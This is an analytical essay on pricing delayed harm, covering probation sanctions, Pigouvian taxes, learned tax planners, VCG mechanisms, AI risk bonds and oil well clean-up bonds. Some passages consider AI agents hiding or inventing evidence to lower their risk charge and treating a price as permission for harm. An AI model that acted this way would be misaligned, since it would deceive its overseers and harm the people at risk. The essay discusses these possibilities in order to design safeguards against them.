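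The idea behind Alm's explanation predates the later failure. In 2009, Hawken and Kleiman warned that Hawaii's officers were unusually well trained, including in motivational interviewing, and that the programme might not work without such staff. But the control group in Hawaii also had officers with that training, so the training could explain the different results only if it made the sanctions themselves more effective.

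Lattimore and colleagues put more emphasis on what HOPE replaced. In two counties, ordinary probation already led to few revocations, so HOPE could not reduce them much. In at least two counties, revocation could lead to no more than 90 days in prison, which weakened the final threat. In one county, officers could already impose short jail stays without a judge. Ordinary probationers in the trial also expected their officers to discover violations and have them arrested, so HOPE may have increased the perceived risk less than its designers hoped. Still, the four counties differed in all these respects, and none had a significant fall in arrests overall.

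Slow hearings are another possible reason. The counties punished at least 91% of violations, but held only 37% to 66% of hearings within three days. The Texas county held hearings fastest and punished more than 99% of violations. HOPE participants there went longer before having their probation revoked, but their arrests did not fall significantly either. Delay therefore probably does not explain the whole difference.

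Some participants may not have minded the penalty much. Most of those who gave long interviews said they hadn't thought much about punishment before breaking a rule. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that HOPE works best for people early in a criminal career, who want to avoid jail, and for older offenders tired of going back. Those in between often had little in their lives that a few days in jail could disrupt, much as a judgment-proof firm has no assets left for a court to take. This hypothesis rests on a small number of interviews, but it would explain why a penalty that was certain to follow had so little effect on some people.

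Critics of HOPE, including the criminologist Francis Cullen, doubted from the start that deterrence alone would reduce crime. They see the programme as a form of zero-tolerance policing. The four-county trial supports their prediction about arrests, but the better attendance and the saliva test results are evidence that probationers respond to sanctions at least somewhat.

### Twice-daily breath tests in South Dakota

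South Dakota began its 24/7 Sobriety programme in 2005, mainly for people arrested repeatedly for drink-driving. A court orders them to stop drinking and take a breath test every morning and evening. Anyone who fails goes straight to jail, usually for a day or two. People who live too far from a test site can wear an ankle bracelet that detects alcohol through the skin.

Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations*, compared the change in arrests in counties that had adopted the programme with the change in counties that had not yet adopted it. Arrests for repeat drink-driving fell by 12%, and arrests for domestic violence fell by 9%. The evidence on traffic crashes was mixed.

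Counting arrests across a whole county avoids a common problem with voluntary or selective programmes, whose participants may be the people most ready to change. But the counties did not adopt the programme at random, and if some also changed their policing at about the same time, the estimate would include the effect of that change.

Two later studies also had favourable results. Nicosia, Kilmer and Heaton (2016) found about 4% fewer deaths in counties with the programme. That is a large effect for a programme that tests a small share of adults, so other causes may account for some of it. Kilmer and Midgette (2020) followed individual drink-drivers and estimated that participation cut the chance of a new arrest or a revocation within a year by nearly half. Neither study was a randomised trial, so the evidence for 24/7 Sobriety is more consistent than the evidence for HOPE but comes from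 weaker study designs.

### Harm that no test registers

Neither programme tested for the harm it was mainly meant to prevent. South Dakota's breath tests could detect alcohol but not a plan to hit someone. Domestic violence could still fall there because drinking contributes to it and the programme punished drinking the same day. In the four HOPE counties, drug use seems to have fallen while arrests hardly changed, possibly because many of those arrests had little to do with drugs.

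An immediate penalty can therefore prevent later harm only by deterring an earlier behaviour that causes it and that a cheap test can detect. For example, a factory worker who buries waste that will leak in ten years could pass a breath test every morning. To deter him, a court would need to test for the burying and know that it was dangerous.

Frequent testing also burdens people who comply. Some HOPE participants lost jobs because they had to leave work for drug tests. Others wanted to stay on the testing schedule after probation because it helped them keep off drugs. Testing works only if people can't evade it, and some participants told Lattimore and colleagues that the drug tests were easy to fool.

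Software could make frequent testing easier, since a monitor can check every action of an AI agent at little cost and with no journey to a test site. But the agent may lack the present bias that an immediate penalty exploits. If it counts every reward within its planning horizon equally, a penalty at the last step of that horizon deters it as much as one at the first. An estimate of present bias (β) in people would then not help a designer set the penalty.

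People and models also learn differently from sanctions. In the HOPE pilot, some people stopped breaking the rules only after one or more stays in jail. A deployed model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a penalty unless somebody retrains it or its memory carries a record of the penalty into later tasks. A model suspended for three days also doesn't lose a job or miss a graduation, so the suspension is a penalty only if the model's objective gives those days some value. The per-step penalties on simulated agents had no measurable effect on violations, which shows that immediate penalties can fail in software as well.

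## Charging for the forecast harm of an action

A court can punish a driver the same day for failing a breath test, but some harm is years away and no test can detect what will cause it. Someone can still estimate how likely that harm is and charge the agent based on the estimate when it acts. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued a century ago that people whose actions harm others should pay a tax equal to the harm. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. When the harm is uncertain, the tax equals the expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability.

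### A price instead of a ban

Suppose an action is worth 10 to an agent, doing nothing is worth 0, and the action has a 1% chance of causing damage of 2,000 at step 10. The expected harm is 20, so the charge is 20 and the agent does not take the action. If the chance of damage is only 0.4%, the charge is 8, and the agent takes the action for a net gain of 2. An agent that plans only three steps ahead responds to the charge in both cases because the charge applies at step 0.

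A charge set only to deter would not separate the two cases.

| Chance of damage | Expected harm | Gain minus expected harm | Flat charge of 11 | Charge equal to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | −10 | stops | stops |
| 0.4% | 8 | 2 | stops | goes ahead |

Actions with a 0.4% risk are worth taking even though a few cause harm. Over 1,000 such actions, agents gain 10,000 and other people lose 8,000 on average. The tax raises 8,000, which is just enough on average to compensate those people. A flat charge of 11 per action would deter agents from taking these actions, and the net gain of 2,000 would be lost.

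The threshold is lower if the agent has a better alternative than doing nothing. If a harmless option is worth 6, the risky action is worth taking only if its expected harm is below 4, which means a chance of damage below 0.2%.

### Taxing the forecast or the damage

A government could instead wait and tax the damage when it happens, but an agent with a short planning horizon would ignore that bill.

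Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that both taxes can fail even when the developer of an AI system does look ahead. Their model has one developer, many households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is. The developer then releases or withdraws the algorithm in the second period. Using the algorithm harms everybody, including the developer, but without a tax the developer counts only its own share of the harm.

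If the developer and society agree about the risk, a tax on realised damage leads the developer to the best decisions in both periods. The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose society puts the chance of damage at 1% and the developer at 0.4%. The developer expects to pay 8 in tax and releases the algorithm, although society expects a net loss of 10. A developer that is certain no damage will occur ignores the tax.

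Limited liability causes a second failure, even when everyone agrees about the risk. A developer that can lose at most 500 treats a 1% chance of owing 2,000 as an expected cost of 5 rather than 20, and goes ahead. A tax on the forecast harm would charge the developer the full 20, which it can afford, before any damage occurs.

The tax on the forecast also mostly corrects for the developer's optimism, because the regulator calculates the tax from society's estimate of the harm. The developer still uses its own estimate for the harm it expects to suffer itself. If 100 people, including the developer, share the expected harm of 20 equally, the tax covers the 19.8 that falls on the other 99. The developer puts its own share at 0.08 instead of 0.2, so the regulator would have to add 0.12 to the tax.

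A larger error arises in the first period. An optimistic developer expects good test results and a profitable release, so it tests on more people than society would want. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, but only the developer knows them, and it could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic. A single tax rate for all developers leads some to test on too many people and others on too few.

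Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limiting the number of test users, then deciding whether to approve or withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this produces the best outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

The taxes they rule out are only those proportional to the number of users, and they note that a tax with a sudden jump could reproduce the limits. Even a proportional tax can produce the right outcome in the second period, but only if it is zero when release is worthwhile and takes all the revenue when it isn't, which amounts to a permit. The success of the limits also depends on the developer having few choices. In an earlier version of the model, which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) published under the same title, the developer also decided how innovative to make its algorithm, and testing and approval did not guarantee the best outcome.

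### Payments that depend on the outcome

If a tax on realised damage fully compensates the victims, they lose nothing, whichever estimate is right. If the chance really is 1%, the optimistic developer loses, because it pays 20 on average instead of the 8 it expected. Guerreiro and colleagues still count this as a failure because they use society's estimate to judge the developer's profit as well.

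For cases where the parties disagree about the harm, the economists Andrei and Garlappi have proposed transfers that depend on the outcome. Suppose the developer promises to pay the people at risk 2,400 if the damage of 2,000 occurs. At the developer's own estimate of 0.4%, the promise has an expected cost of 9.6, which leaves a profit of 0.4. The people at risk believe the chance is 1%, so they expect to receive 24 against an expected harm of 20. Both sides therefore accept the transfer, even though they still disagree about the chance of damage.

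The agreement protects the people at risk, but it doesn't make the action worthwhile. If those people are right about the 1%, the developer loses 14 on average and they gain only 4. A short-sighted agent would also ignore the promise unless a long-horizon party charged for it immediately. If that party were optimistic, it would charge too little.

### A tax planner that learns from experience

In a simulation, a program can learn the right taxes by trying them out. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a central "tax planner" for groups of self-interested agents (the title stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax). The planner sees the state of the game and every agent's action. At each step it sets a tax rate θ for each agent and a share δ of the revenue that the agent gets back as an allowance. An agent with reward r then receives

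r − θr + δ × (total tax collected).

The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards over the whole episode, so the planner has an incentive to tax an action now if that action reduces other agents' rewards later.

One test used a game called Escape Room, in which an agent gets 10 points for opening the door and loses 1 for any other change of position. The door opens only if enough other agents are holding levers. With two agents, one must hold a lever, so together they can earn at most 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents, two must hold levers, so the most they can earn is 8. An agent gains nothing by holding a lever itself, and agents trained only on their own rewards failed to escape.

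With the planner, both groups reached the best total and left in a single step. The planner taxed the agent at the door and gave the proceeds to those at the levers. In the two-agent game, a 20% tax on the reward of 10 would turn the lever-holder's loss of 1 into a gain of 1. Another method, in which agents learn to reward one another, came close to the best total but was less stable.

The other test, Cleanup, includes some delay. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, while waste builds up and slows the growth of new apples. Cleaning earns nothing. Hua and colleagues ran the game with two agents on small maps for 50 steps, and with five agents on a larger map for 1,000 steps. The pairs came close to the best total. Several rival methods also did so on the smallest map, but some did much worse on a slightly larger one.

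The five-agent groups with the planner did better than groups trained with three rival methods. In one episode, two agents picked apples full time, one only cleaned, and two did both. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance. Hua and colleagues report most of these results as learning curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Hua and colleagues define an agent's effect on others as the group's best possible long-run reward minus what the group gets when this agent deviates. Their printed formula adds that difference to the agent's reward, which would encourage it to cause harm, so the sign must be wrong.

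Even with the sign corrected, the charge can be too small. Suppose a deviation raises the agent's reward by 4 and lowers the others' combined reward by 6. The group loses 2, so the tax is 2 and the agent still gains 2 after tax. A Pigouvian tax would be 6. The trained planner can avoid this mistake because it learns from the group's total reward instead of applying the formula.

The agents in these games learned from discounted rewards over the whole episode, so they were not short-sighted. The experiments show that a learned tax can correct selfishness, but not how well it would work on agents with a short planning horizon. The tax is also a percentage of the agent's current reward, so a harmful action that earns nothing at that step is not taxed. The planner could replay its games many times and learn from how each one ended. It would have far fewer outcomes to learn from if the damage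 took ten years to appear and followed one action in a hundred.

### Letting those who would be harmed set the price

No central planner needs to estimate the harm if the people or agents who would suffer it can state their own losses. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, build on an auction method called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. (This is a different Ng from the co-author of the shaping theorem.) At each step, every participant reports how much each possible joint action is worth to it, including later effects. The mechanism chooses the action with the highest total value and charges each participant

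(the most the others could have got) − (what the others get from the chosen action).

Suppose the agent values its action at 10 and a resident expects to lose 8 from it. The net value is 2, so the action goes ahead. Without the agent, the resident would have lost nothing, so the agent pays 8, the same as the Pigouvian tax.

If the resident expects to lose 20, the total is −10 and the action does not go ahead. The agent then pays nothing, but the formula charges the resident 10 because her objection prevented the agent from gaining 10. Ng and colleagues find the same oddity in a sale, where an owner has to pay to keep an object. One solution is to charge nobody if the sale or action does not go ahead. In the case with the loss of 8, the agent would then pay 8 and the resident would receive 10, so somebody else would have to provide the missing 2.

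Participants in the mechanism can have different planning horizons, which matters for delayed harm. Ng and colleagues illustrate this with two agents at the entrance of a tunnel that has treasure at the end. An agent that sees 50 steps ahead puts no value on entering if the treasure is 100 steps away. Similarly, if the resident looks only three steps ahead, she reports a loss of 0 for damage at step 10, and the agent pays nothing. A trustee who looks further ahead could report the loss for her, and the short-sighted agent would pay for it immediately.

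Ng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each participant's best strategy if all the others report honestly. The proof assumes that everyone fully understands the environment and the mechanism, and Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme. Participants must also calculate their values in the same way.

In the tunnel example, the treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report those values, the first agent enters and pays 90. But if only the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay, it reports 10, and the mechanism sends in the second agent, even though the treasure is worth less to it. A forecaster could distort the price of harm in the same way by subtracting expected compensation from the loss it reports when others don't.

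### AI risk bonds

Investors could also put a price on later harm by buying AI risk bonds. This proposed investment is modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to pass on losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Unlike a bond that an agent puts up before acting, an AI risk bond is a loan from investors. A developer defines a harmful event in advance and sells the bond, and a third party holds the investors' money in escrow, which for catastrophe bonds typically lasts three to five years. If the event happens, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with a return for taking the risk.

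That return is a price for harm that may be years away. Suppose investors put up 2,000, ordinary interest is zero, and they care only about the average result. If the chance of losing everything is 1%, they need an extra return of 2,000 × 0.01/0.99, or 20.2. If it is 0.4%, they need 8.03. These returns are almost the same as the Pigouvian prices.

Most investors dislike risk, so they ask for a higher return. The model behind the proposal gives an investor who ends up with w times the original stake a utility of 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The bond must offer the same average utility as a safe investment. With a = 1, the required extra return is 35 at a 1% risk and 13.8 at 0.4%. Since 13.8 is more than the 10 the action is worth, the bond would stop the worthwhile action too. Investors who hold many unrelated bonds would probably accept less.

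In the same model, investors accept a lower return when they expect the AI system to do more good on average. They also do so when they are more certain of its effects, provided the harmful event is worse than the average outcome they expect. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to make their systems safer and to disclose more about them.

The proposal is less convincing on who should define the harmful event. It leaves the definition to the developer, on the assumption that investors will demand a higher return if the definition is too narrow. But a narrow definition makes investors less likely to lose their money, which in the model lowers the return they demand. The developer and the investors would both benefit from leaving harms out of the definition, so someone who represents the victims would have to insist on a broad one.

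The developer pays the return on the whole bond, so the price affects the agent only if the developer turns it into a charge for each action. The same is true of an underwriter's premium for a whole system.

### How many cases it takes to check a forecast

All these designs depend on someone being able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.4% risk. In 1,000 similar cases, damage would occur 10 times on average at the higher rate and 4 times at the lower. In 100 cases, the averages would be 1 and 0.4, and having no damage at all would be common at either rate.

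Suppose a regulator suspects that a forecast of 0.4% is too low. The regulator wants no more than a 5% chance of rejecting the forecast if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 1%. The usual approximation for the number of independent cases needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.004 × 0.996) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / 0.006]² ≈ 980.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. An exact calculation gives slightly more than 1,100 cases. If the regulator starts from 1% and wants evidence that the rate is really 0.4%, the approximation gives about 1,300.

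Each case must also be old enough for the damage to have appeared. If a step is a year, the regulator needs about 1,000 actions from at least ten years ago, all similar enough to the present one to have the same risk. Few AI systems stay the same for that long. Forecasters can use other evidence, such as near misses or early signs of damage, but then they also need to know how often these lead to the damage itself.

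An error in the charge matters while evidence about the true rate of harm is still accumulating. If the true rate is 1% and the charge is 8, then 1,000 actions bring the agents 10,000 and cause average damage of 20,000. If the true rate is 0.4% and the charge is 20, the net gain forgone on 1,000 actions is only 2,000, but agents stop taking the action, so the regulator may never discover the mistake.

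### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Decision markets have the same problem. Traders bet on what would follow each available action, and someone uses the prices to choose an action. The market refunds bets on actions that nobody takes, so those forecasts are never tested.

A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose she has publicly estimated the risk at 0.4% and now fears that her record will soon look bad. If she raises her estimate to 0.6%, the price becomes 12 and agents stop taking the action, so it causes no further damage that could contradict her.

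Randomised choice can remove this incentive. The decision-maker lets the action go ahead in, say, one in 100 cases chosen at random, whatever the forecast, and multiplies the forecaster's usual reward or penalty for accuracy by 100 in those cases. Her average payment is then the same as if she received the ordinary payment every time. She therefore gains nothing on average by stopping the action, as long as her payment in every case is divided by the chance that the action would go ahead.

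This method is slow and sometimes costly. If the action is forced in one of every 100 decisions, collecting 1,000 cases takes about 100,000 decisions. If the true risk is 1%, each forced action has a net cost of 10 on average, or 0.1 per decision. The forecaster also needs enough money to cover penalties 100 times the usual size.

That may be acceptable for damage of 2,000, but nobody should take an action that might cause a catastrophe just to test a forecast. A small trial, such as the beta test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, can limit the damage, though it may miss harm that appears only when many people use the system.

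### Forecasters who will be gone by then

A forecaster who collects a fee today and faces no penalty at step 10 may be as short-sighted as the agent. Holding back part of the fee until the outcome is known gives the forecaster a reason to care about accuracy, provided the forecaster is still around to receive it.

Traders can have shorter horizons if they can sell their contracts. A trader who expects others to notice the risk next year can buy today and sell to them then. But someone has to hold the contract until the damage appears or fails to appear, because otherwise the earlier prices wouldn't be forecasts of the damage.

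Some pricing mistakes also cost traders more to correct than they would earn, because correcting them ties up money for years. Suppose a contract pays 2,000 if the damage occurs within ten years, and traders price it at 20, as if the risk were 1%. A trader who knows that the risk is 0.4% can sell the contract and expect a profit of 12. But she must set aside another 1,980 in case she has to pay. If that money earns one percentage point less per year than it would elsewhere, she loses about 200 over ten years.

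A price that is too low is much cheaper to correct than one that is too high. If traders price the contract at 8 and the risk is really 1%, a buyer pays only 8 for something worth 20 on average. Prices in such a market would therefore tend to be too high for small risks, which protects people from harm but stops some worthwhile actions.

### Evidence that the agent can influence

An agent can reduce its charge by making an action look safer. If it makes a 1% risk look like 0.4%, it gains 2 from an action it would otherwise have to give up. If it hides the risk completely, it gains 10. It will accept a loss of up to those amounts to hide evidence, much as an agent with a shaped reward seeks out a state that the harm estimator wrongly rates as safe.

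A VCG mechanism doesn't prevent this. It gives participants a reason to report their losses honestly, but a resident who has seen only misleading evidence will honestly report too small a loss.

The forecaster can respond by charging the higher amount whenever evidence is missing. An agent whose action has a 0.4% risk then gains 2 by proving it. An agent whose action has a 1% risk no longer benefits from hiding the evidence, but it would still benefit from inventing some, so the forecaster needs records that the agent cannot edit and occasional checks by someone else. The forecaster also has to know what evidence should exist, because a log with no entry for a dangerous action may look complete.

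### A price read as permission

A Pigouvian tax is meant to permit harm when the gain is large enough, which is a problem if the agent would otherwise have refused the action. A model that acts from habit, as GPT-4o Mini seemed to in the donation game, might avoid a harmful action until its instructions include a price for it, and then compare 10 with 8 and go ahead. No experiment described so far has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to keep outright bans for harm that money cannot repair.

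A price for each action can hide how much harm could occur at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each pay 8 for an action with a 0.4% risk of causing damage of 2,000. If the risks are independent, about four copies cause damage on average, and the 8,000 collected covers it. If one shared fault causes all the damage, there is a 0.4% chance of losing 2 million at once. The expected harm is the same, but the 8,000 would cover less than half a percent of that loss. A regulator can limit the number of copies, as Guerreiro and colleagues limit the number of test users, and charge the price only within that limit.

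## Clean-up bonds for oil and gas wells

Every oil or gas well eventually stops producing and must then be plugged, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. The operator has to pay for plugging when the well no longer earns anything, and a firm that owns little else may go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. Regulators therefore require operators to put up a bond in advance. This is often a guarantee from a surety company, which promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the operator doesn't clean up.

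### The judgment-proof problem

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 in damage. He is liable for the full amount, but he treats the accident as if it would cost him only $30,000.

Suppose that spending x on precautions leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes damage L. The best level of precaution for society minimises

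x + p(x) × L.

A firm that cares only about its average result, and whose assets y are less than L, minimises x + p(x) × y instead. Suppose the firm has $30,000 in assets, and $3,000 of precautions would cut the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The precautions would save society $5,000 on average but save the firm only $1,500 (5% of $30,000), so the firm does without them. Shavell shows that such firms also take on too many risky activities.

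Bankruptcy therefore has much the same effect as the end of a planning horizon. Once the damage exceeds the firm's assets, making it ten times larger does not add to the owners' losses. However, the firm may already foresee the damage, so making it plan further ahead would not help. Its owners can even lower the limit on their losses by paying themselves the profits while the well produces, leaving little money to plug it.

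### How a surety premium brings the bill forward

If the firm must insure against the whole $100,000, it pays for the risk while it still has money. A fair premium would be $10,000 without the precautions and $5,000 with them. The firm now saves $5,000 by spending $3,000, so it takes the precautions.

Compulsory insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can see what the firm does and set the premium accordingly. A fully insured firm that pays a flat premium has no reason to take precautions. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance can therefore make firms less careful than they would be if they were uninsured and had only their own assets to lose.

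Few judgment-proof firms would buy full cover voluntarily, which is the argument for making it compulsory. The firm with $30,000, for example, would spend seven-tenths of its premium on losses it would never have to bear.

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers in Texas set premiums based on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. A surety that assessed operators this way might charge a sound one 2% of the bond each year and a risky one 10%, whereas a refundable deposit of the same size for every operator would not distinguish between them. On a $50,000 bond, the risky operator would pay $4,000 more every year, long before any well needed plugging.

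### The Texas requirement of 2001

In June 2001, Texas legislators passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post bonds, which only some had needed to do before. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's records to measure what happened after the law passed.

The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. For a year, some firms needed a bond while similar firms did not yet. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, assigns the renewal months, so firms could not delay the requirement by choosing a late month. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that firms with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases.

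The appendix covers 8,235 operators that reported production in the six years before the requirement. A fifth had annual revenue below about $26,600 (in 2010 dollars) and four-fifths were below about $1.05 million, while the largest had $2.3 billion. Boomhower sorted the firms into five equal groups by size. The table shows the percentage of each group that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

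| Size of firm | 2001–02 | 2002–03 (requirement phased in) | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, the share of firms that exited rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and nearly all the extra exits were small firms. A national fall in drilling could have produced the same pattern, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had not changed its bond rules. That comparison gave an increase of 7.5 points.

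Among the smallest four-fifths of firms, those that stayed also produced about 5% less once they needed a bond, compared with firms whose renewal month had not yet come. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or the three years after.

Much of the missing output moved to other firms. In the three smallest groups, 15.6% of leases (rights to drill on a piece of land) changed operator during the year of the requirement, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. For their high-quality leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower found that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

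### Abandoned wells, violations and blowouts

Firms that left the industry before the requirement abandoned about 0.08 wells for every lease they had operated, and firms that left afterwards abandoned about 0.025. The total number of these orphan wells, which the state may have to plug, fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

The improvement came from small firms. By March 2003, the requirement applied to every firm. Between the three years before that date and the three years after, orphan wells per lease fell from 0.089 to 0.029 among the smallest four-fifths of firms, and from 0.017 to 0.010 among the largest fifth. The change among the largest firms is too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison with Louisiana supports the result, although few Louisiana firms exited during the period and the estimate is imprecise.

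In regressions that allow for existing trends, violations per lease of two rules that protect water fell by 22% to 24%. One of those estimates narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so the size of the drop is uncertain. When Boomhower gave more weight to firms with more leases and looked only at the three years before and after June 2001, violations fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest four-fifths of firms.

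Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by about 69% per active drilling rig, or 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so it is unclear whether small firms were responsible for the improvement. He also checked all the Railroad Commission's other rule changes from 2001 and 2002. Most were procedural and unlikely to have had such effects.

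### More careful firms and departed firms

A fall in violations doesn't prove that any firm became more careful. Suppose 90 firms commit one violation a year each and ten others commit three each, 120 in total. If the ten close and the other 90 take over their wells without changing their own habits, the total falls by a sixth, to 100.

The American Economic Association attributes the fall in Texas partly to better practices and partly to the departure of the small drillers with the worst records. The regressions in the appendix compare average rates before and after the law rather than following the same firms, so they do not measure how much each cause contributed.

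The timing is also consistent with both explanations, that firms improved and that weak firms left. Firms had nine months between the law's passage and the first deadline, and those with poor records had good reason to improve them before asking for a bond. But weak firms were already leaving in those months. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the exit rate rose from 10.0% in 2000–01 to 16.5% in 2001–02.

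A regulator who wants to repeat the result elsewhere needs to know whether the old operators reformed or better ones replaced them, even though it makes no difference to the groundwater under a given lease. Texas had larger firms willing to take over good leases. Where no sound firm wants the wells, driving out careless operators may leave the state with more wells to plug.

The requirement also came too late for some firms. A firm that closed at its renewal date in 2002 instead of buying a bond left no surety to pay for cleaning up its wells.

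### The cost of excluding sound small firms

If regulators admitted only firms rich enough to pay for any damage, they would avoid bankruptcies but keep out firms that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has an expected loss of $100,000. An owner willing to pay the $100,000 should be able to run the plant. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude such an owner who has less, while compulsory insurance at a fair price would not.

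Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance requirements can also keep out people with few assets who should have been allowed to operate. This can happen when the insurer can't tell good firms from bad ones. Suppose a sound operator earns $5,000 a year and has a 2% annual chance of leaving behind a $100,000 clean-up, while a careless operator earns $7,000 and has a 10% chance.

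| Operator | Yearly profit before premium | Expected clean-up cost | With a premium equal to its own risk | With a shared premium of $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | $5,000 | $2,000 | stays | leaves |
| Careless | $7,000 | $10,000 | leaves | stays |

If half the operators are careless and the surety charges everyone the average premium of $6,000, the sound operators leave. Each departure loses a net benefit of $3,000 a year. Once the surety finds that it is covering only careless operators, it raises the premium to $10,000, and they leave too.

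A surety that cannot judge an operator may also ask for collateral. If it demands the full value of the bond in cash, the operator needs as much money as it would under a minimum asset rule, which removes the main advantage of using a surety.

It is hard to judge how far this happened in Texas. A $1,000 premium would have taken almost 4% of revenue from a firm earning $26,600, so some firms probably left because they were small rather than careless. It is unclear from their exit rates how many would have plugged their wells without a bond. Output fell modestly, and Boomhower found that the production that stopped, rather than moving to other firms, was expensive to extract and may have done more harm than good.

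### Selling the well instead of plugging it

A large firm with plenty of assets can't easily use bankruptcy to escape a clean-up bill, but it can sell the well to a firm that can. Suppose a well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $70,000 to plug. The well is worth −$40,000 to a large firm that will have to plug it, but $30,000 to a buyer that will take the income and go bankrupt. If the seller paid the buyer $10,000 to take the well, the seller would be $30,000 better off and the buyer $40,000 better off. The public would have to pay the $70,000 to plug it.

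In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman looked for such transfers in the 1992 to 2023 records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. These states account for about 45% of American oil and gas production. NBER's summary of the work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that 8% of wells changed operator in a typical year. That figure excludes several large company mergers and implies that an average well changes hands every 13 years.

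A well at the 25th percentile of expected future revenue was about 2 percentage points more likely to be sold than one at the 75th. Except among the most valuable quarter of wells, buyers were on average smaller than sellers.

Armitage and colleagues then looked at wells that had stopped producing. Five years after a transfer, operators were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged a transferred well than one that had stayed with its owner. The gap was wider when the buyer was small. Compared with wells that large firms had kept, wells were about 9 points less likely to be plugged if they had passed from a large firm to a small one, about 13 points less likely if they had passed between small firms, and about 4 points less likely if a small firm had kept them.

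Some of these sales may have an innocent explanation, which is that a small firm may run an old well more cheaply than a large firm could and keep it profitable for longer. The production records fit this explanation. Transferred wells produced about as much as other wells, and those that went to small firms produced less but were more likely to stay in operation.

Lower operating costs are a weaker explanation for the gap in plugging, because that comparison covers only wells that had stopped producing. An operator with low costs might still keep an idle well open in the hope of restarting it when prices rise. Sellers may also prefer to sell the wells that would be expensive to plug. The evidence is consistent with firms avoiding clean-up costs, but it doesn't show how many sales took place for that reason.

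A sale can have both motives. If the buyer in the example has lower costs and can earn $45,000 from the well instead of $30,000, the sale creates a real gain of $15,000, but it also shifts a $70,000 cost to the public. Suppose the buyer must first obtain a bond for the full $70,000, and the surety, certain that the buyer will default, charges the whole amount.

| Buyer | Value of well to seller | Value to buyer without a bond | Value to buyer with a full bond |
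|---|---|---|---|
| Same running costs as seller | −$40,000 | $30,000 | −$40,000 |
| Lower running costs | −$40,000 | $45,000 | −$25,000 |

A correctly priced bond stops harmful sales while still allowing useful ones. With the full bond, a buyer that is no better at running wells has no reason to take this one. The operator with lower costs can still buy it, because the $15,000 difference remains.

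The bond has to apply to each well that changes hands. If a fixed-size bond covers all of a firm's wells in a state, buying another well adds nothing to the bond's cost unless the regulator or the surety reacts. Another solution is to keep the seller liable if the buyer fails to plug the well. Shavell recommends extending liability to another party when that party has assets of its own and some control over the risk. A seller can at least control whom it sells to.

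In Texas in 2002, good leases moved from small firms to larger ones, while in the four-state study poor wells moved from larger firms to small ones. Both may have gone to the firms that could carry the liability most cheaply. Those were large firms with good records when Texas made operators pay for the liability, but where bonds are too small to cover the clean-up, they are firms that can leave without paying for the rest.

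### Bonds that cover a small part of the cost

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for drilling, used minimum bonds set in the 1950s and 1960s until it raised them in 2024. Before the increase, the bonds it held averaged $2,122 a well, about 3% of the estimated clean-up cost of $71,000.

An operator that abandons an average well under such a bond forfeits $2,122 and avoids a cost of $71,000. The surety can't lose more than $2,122 either, so it has no reason to charge more than that, even if it is certain the operator will default. The premium therefore makes the operator pay early for only the part of the clean-up cost that the bond covers. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the low bonds had not provided enough security to prevent orphan wells, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration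 proposes shifting billions in well plugging costs to taxpayers* (2026).

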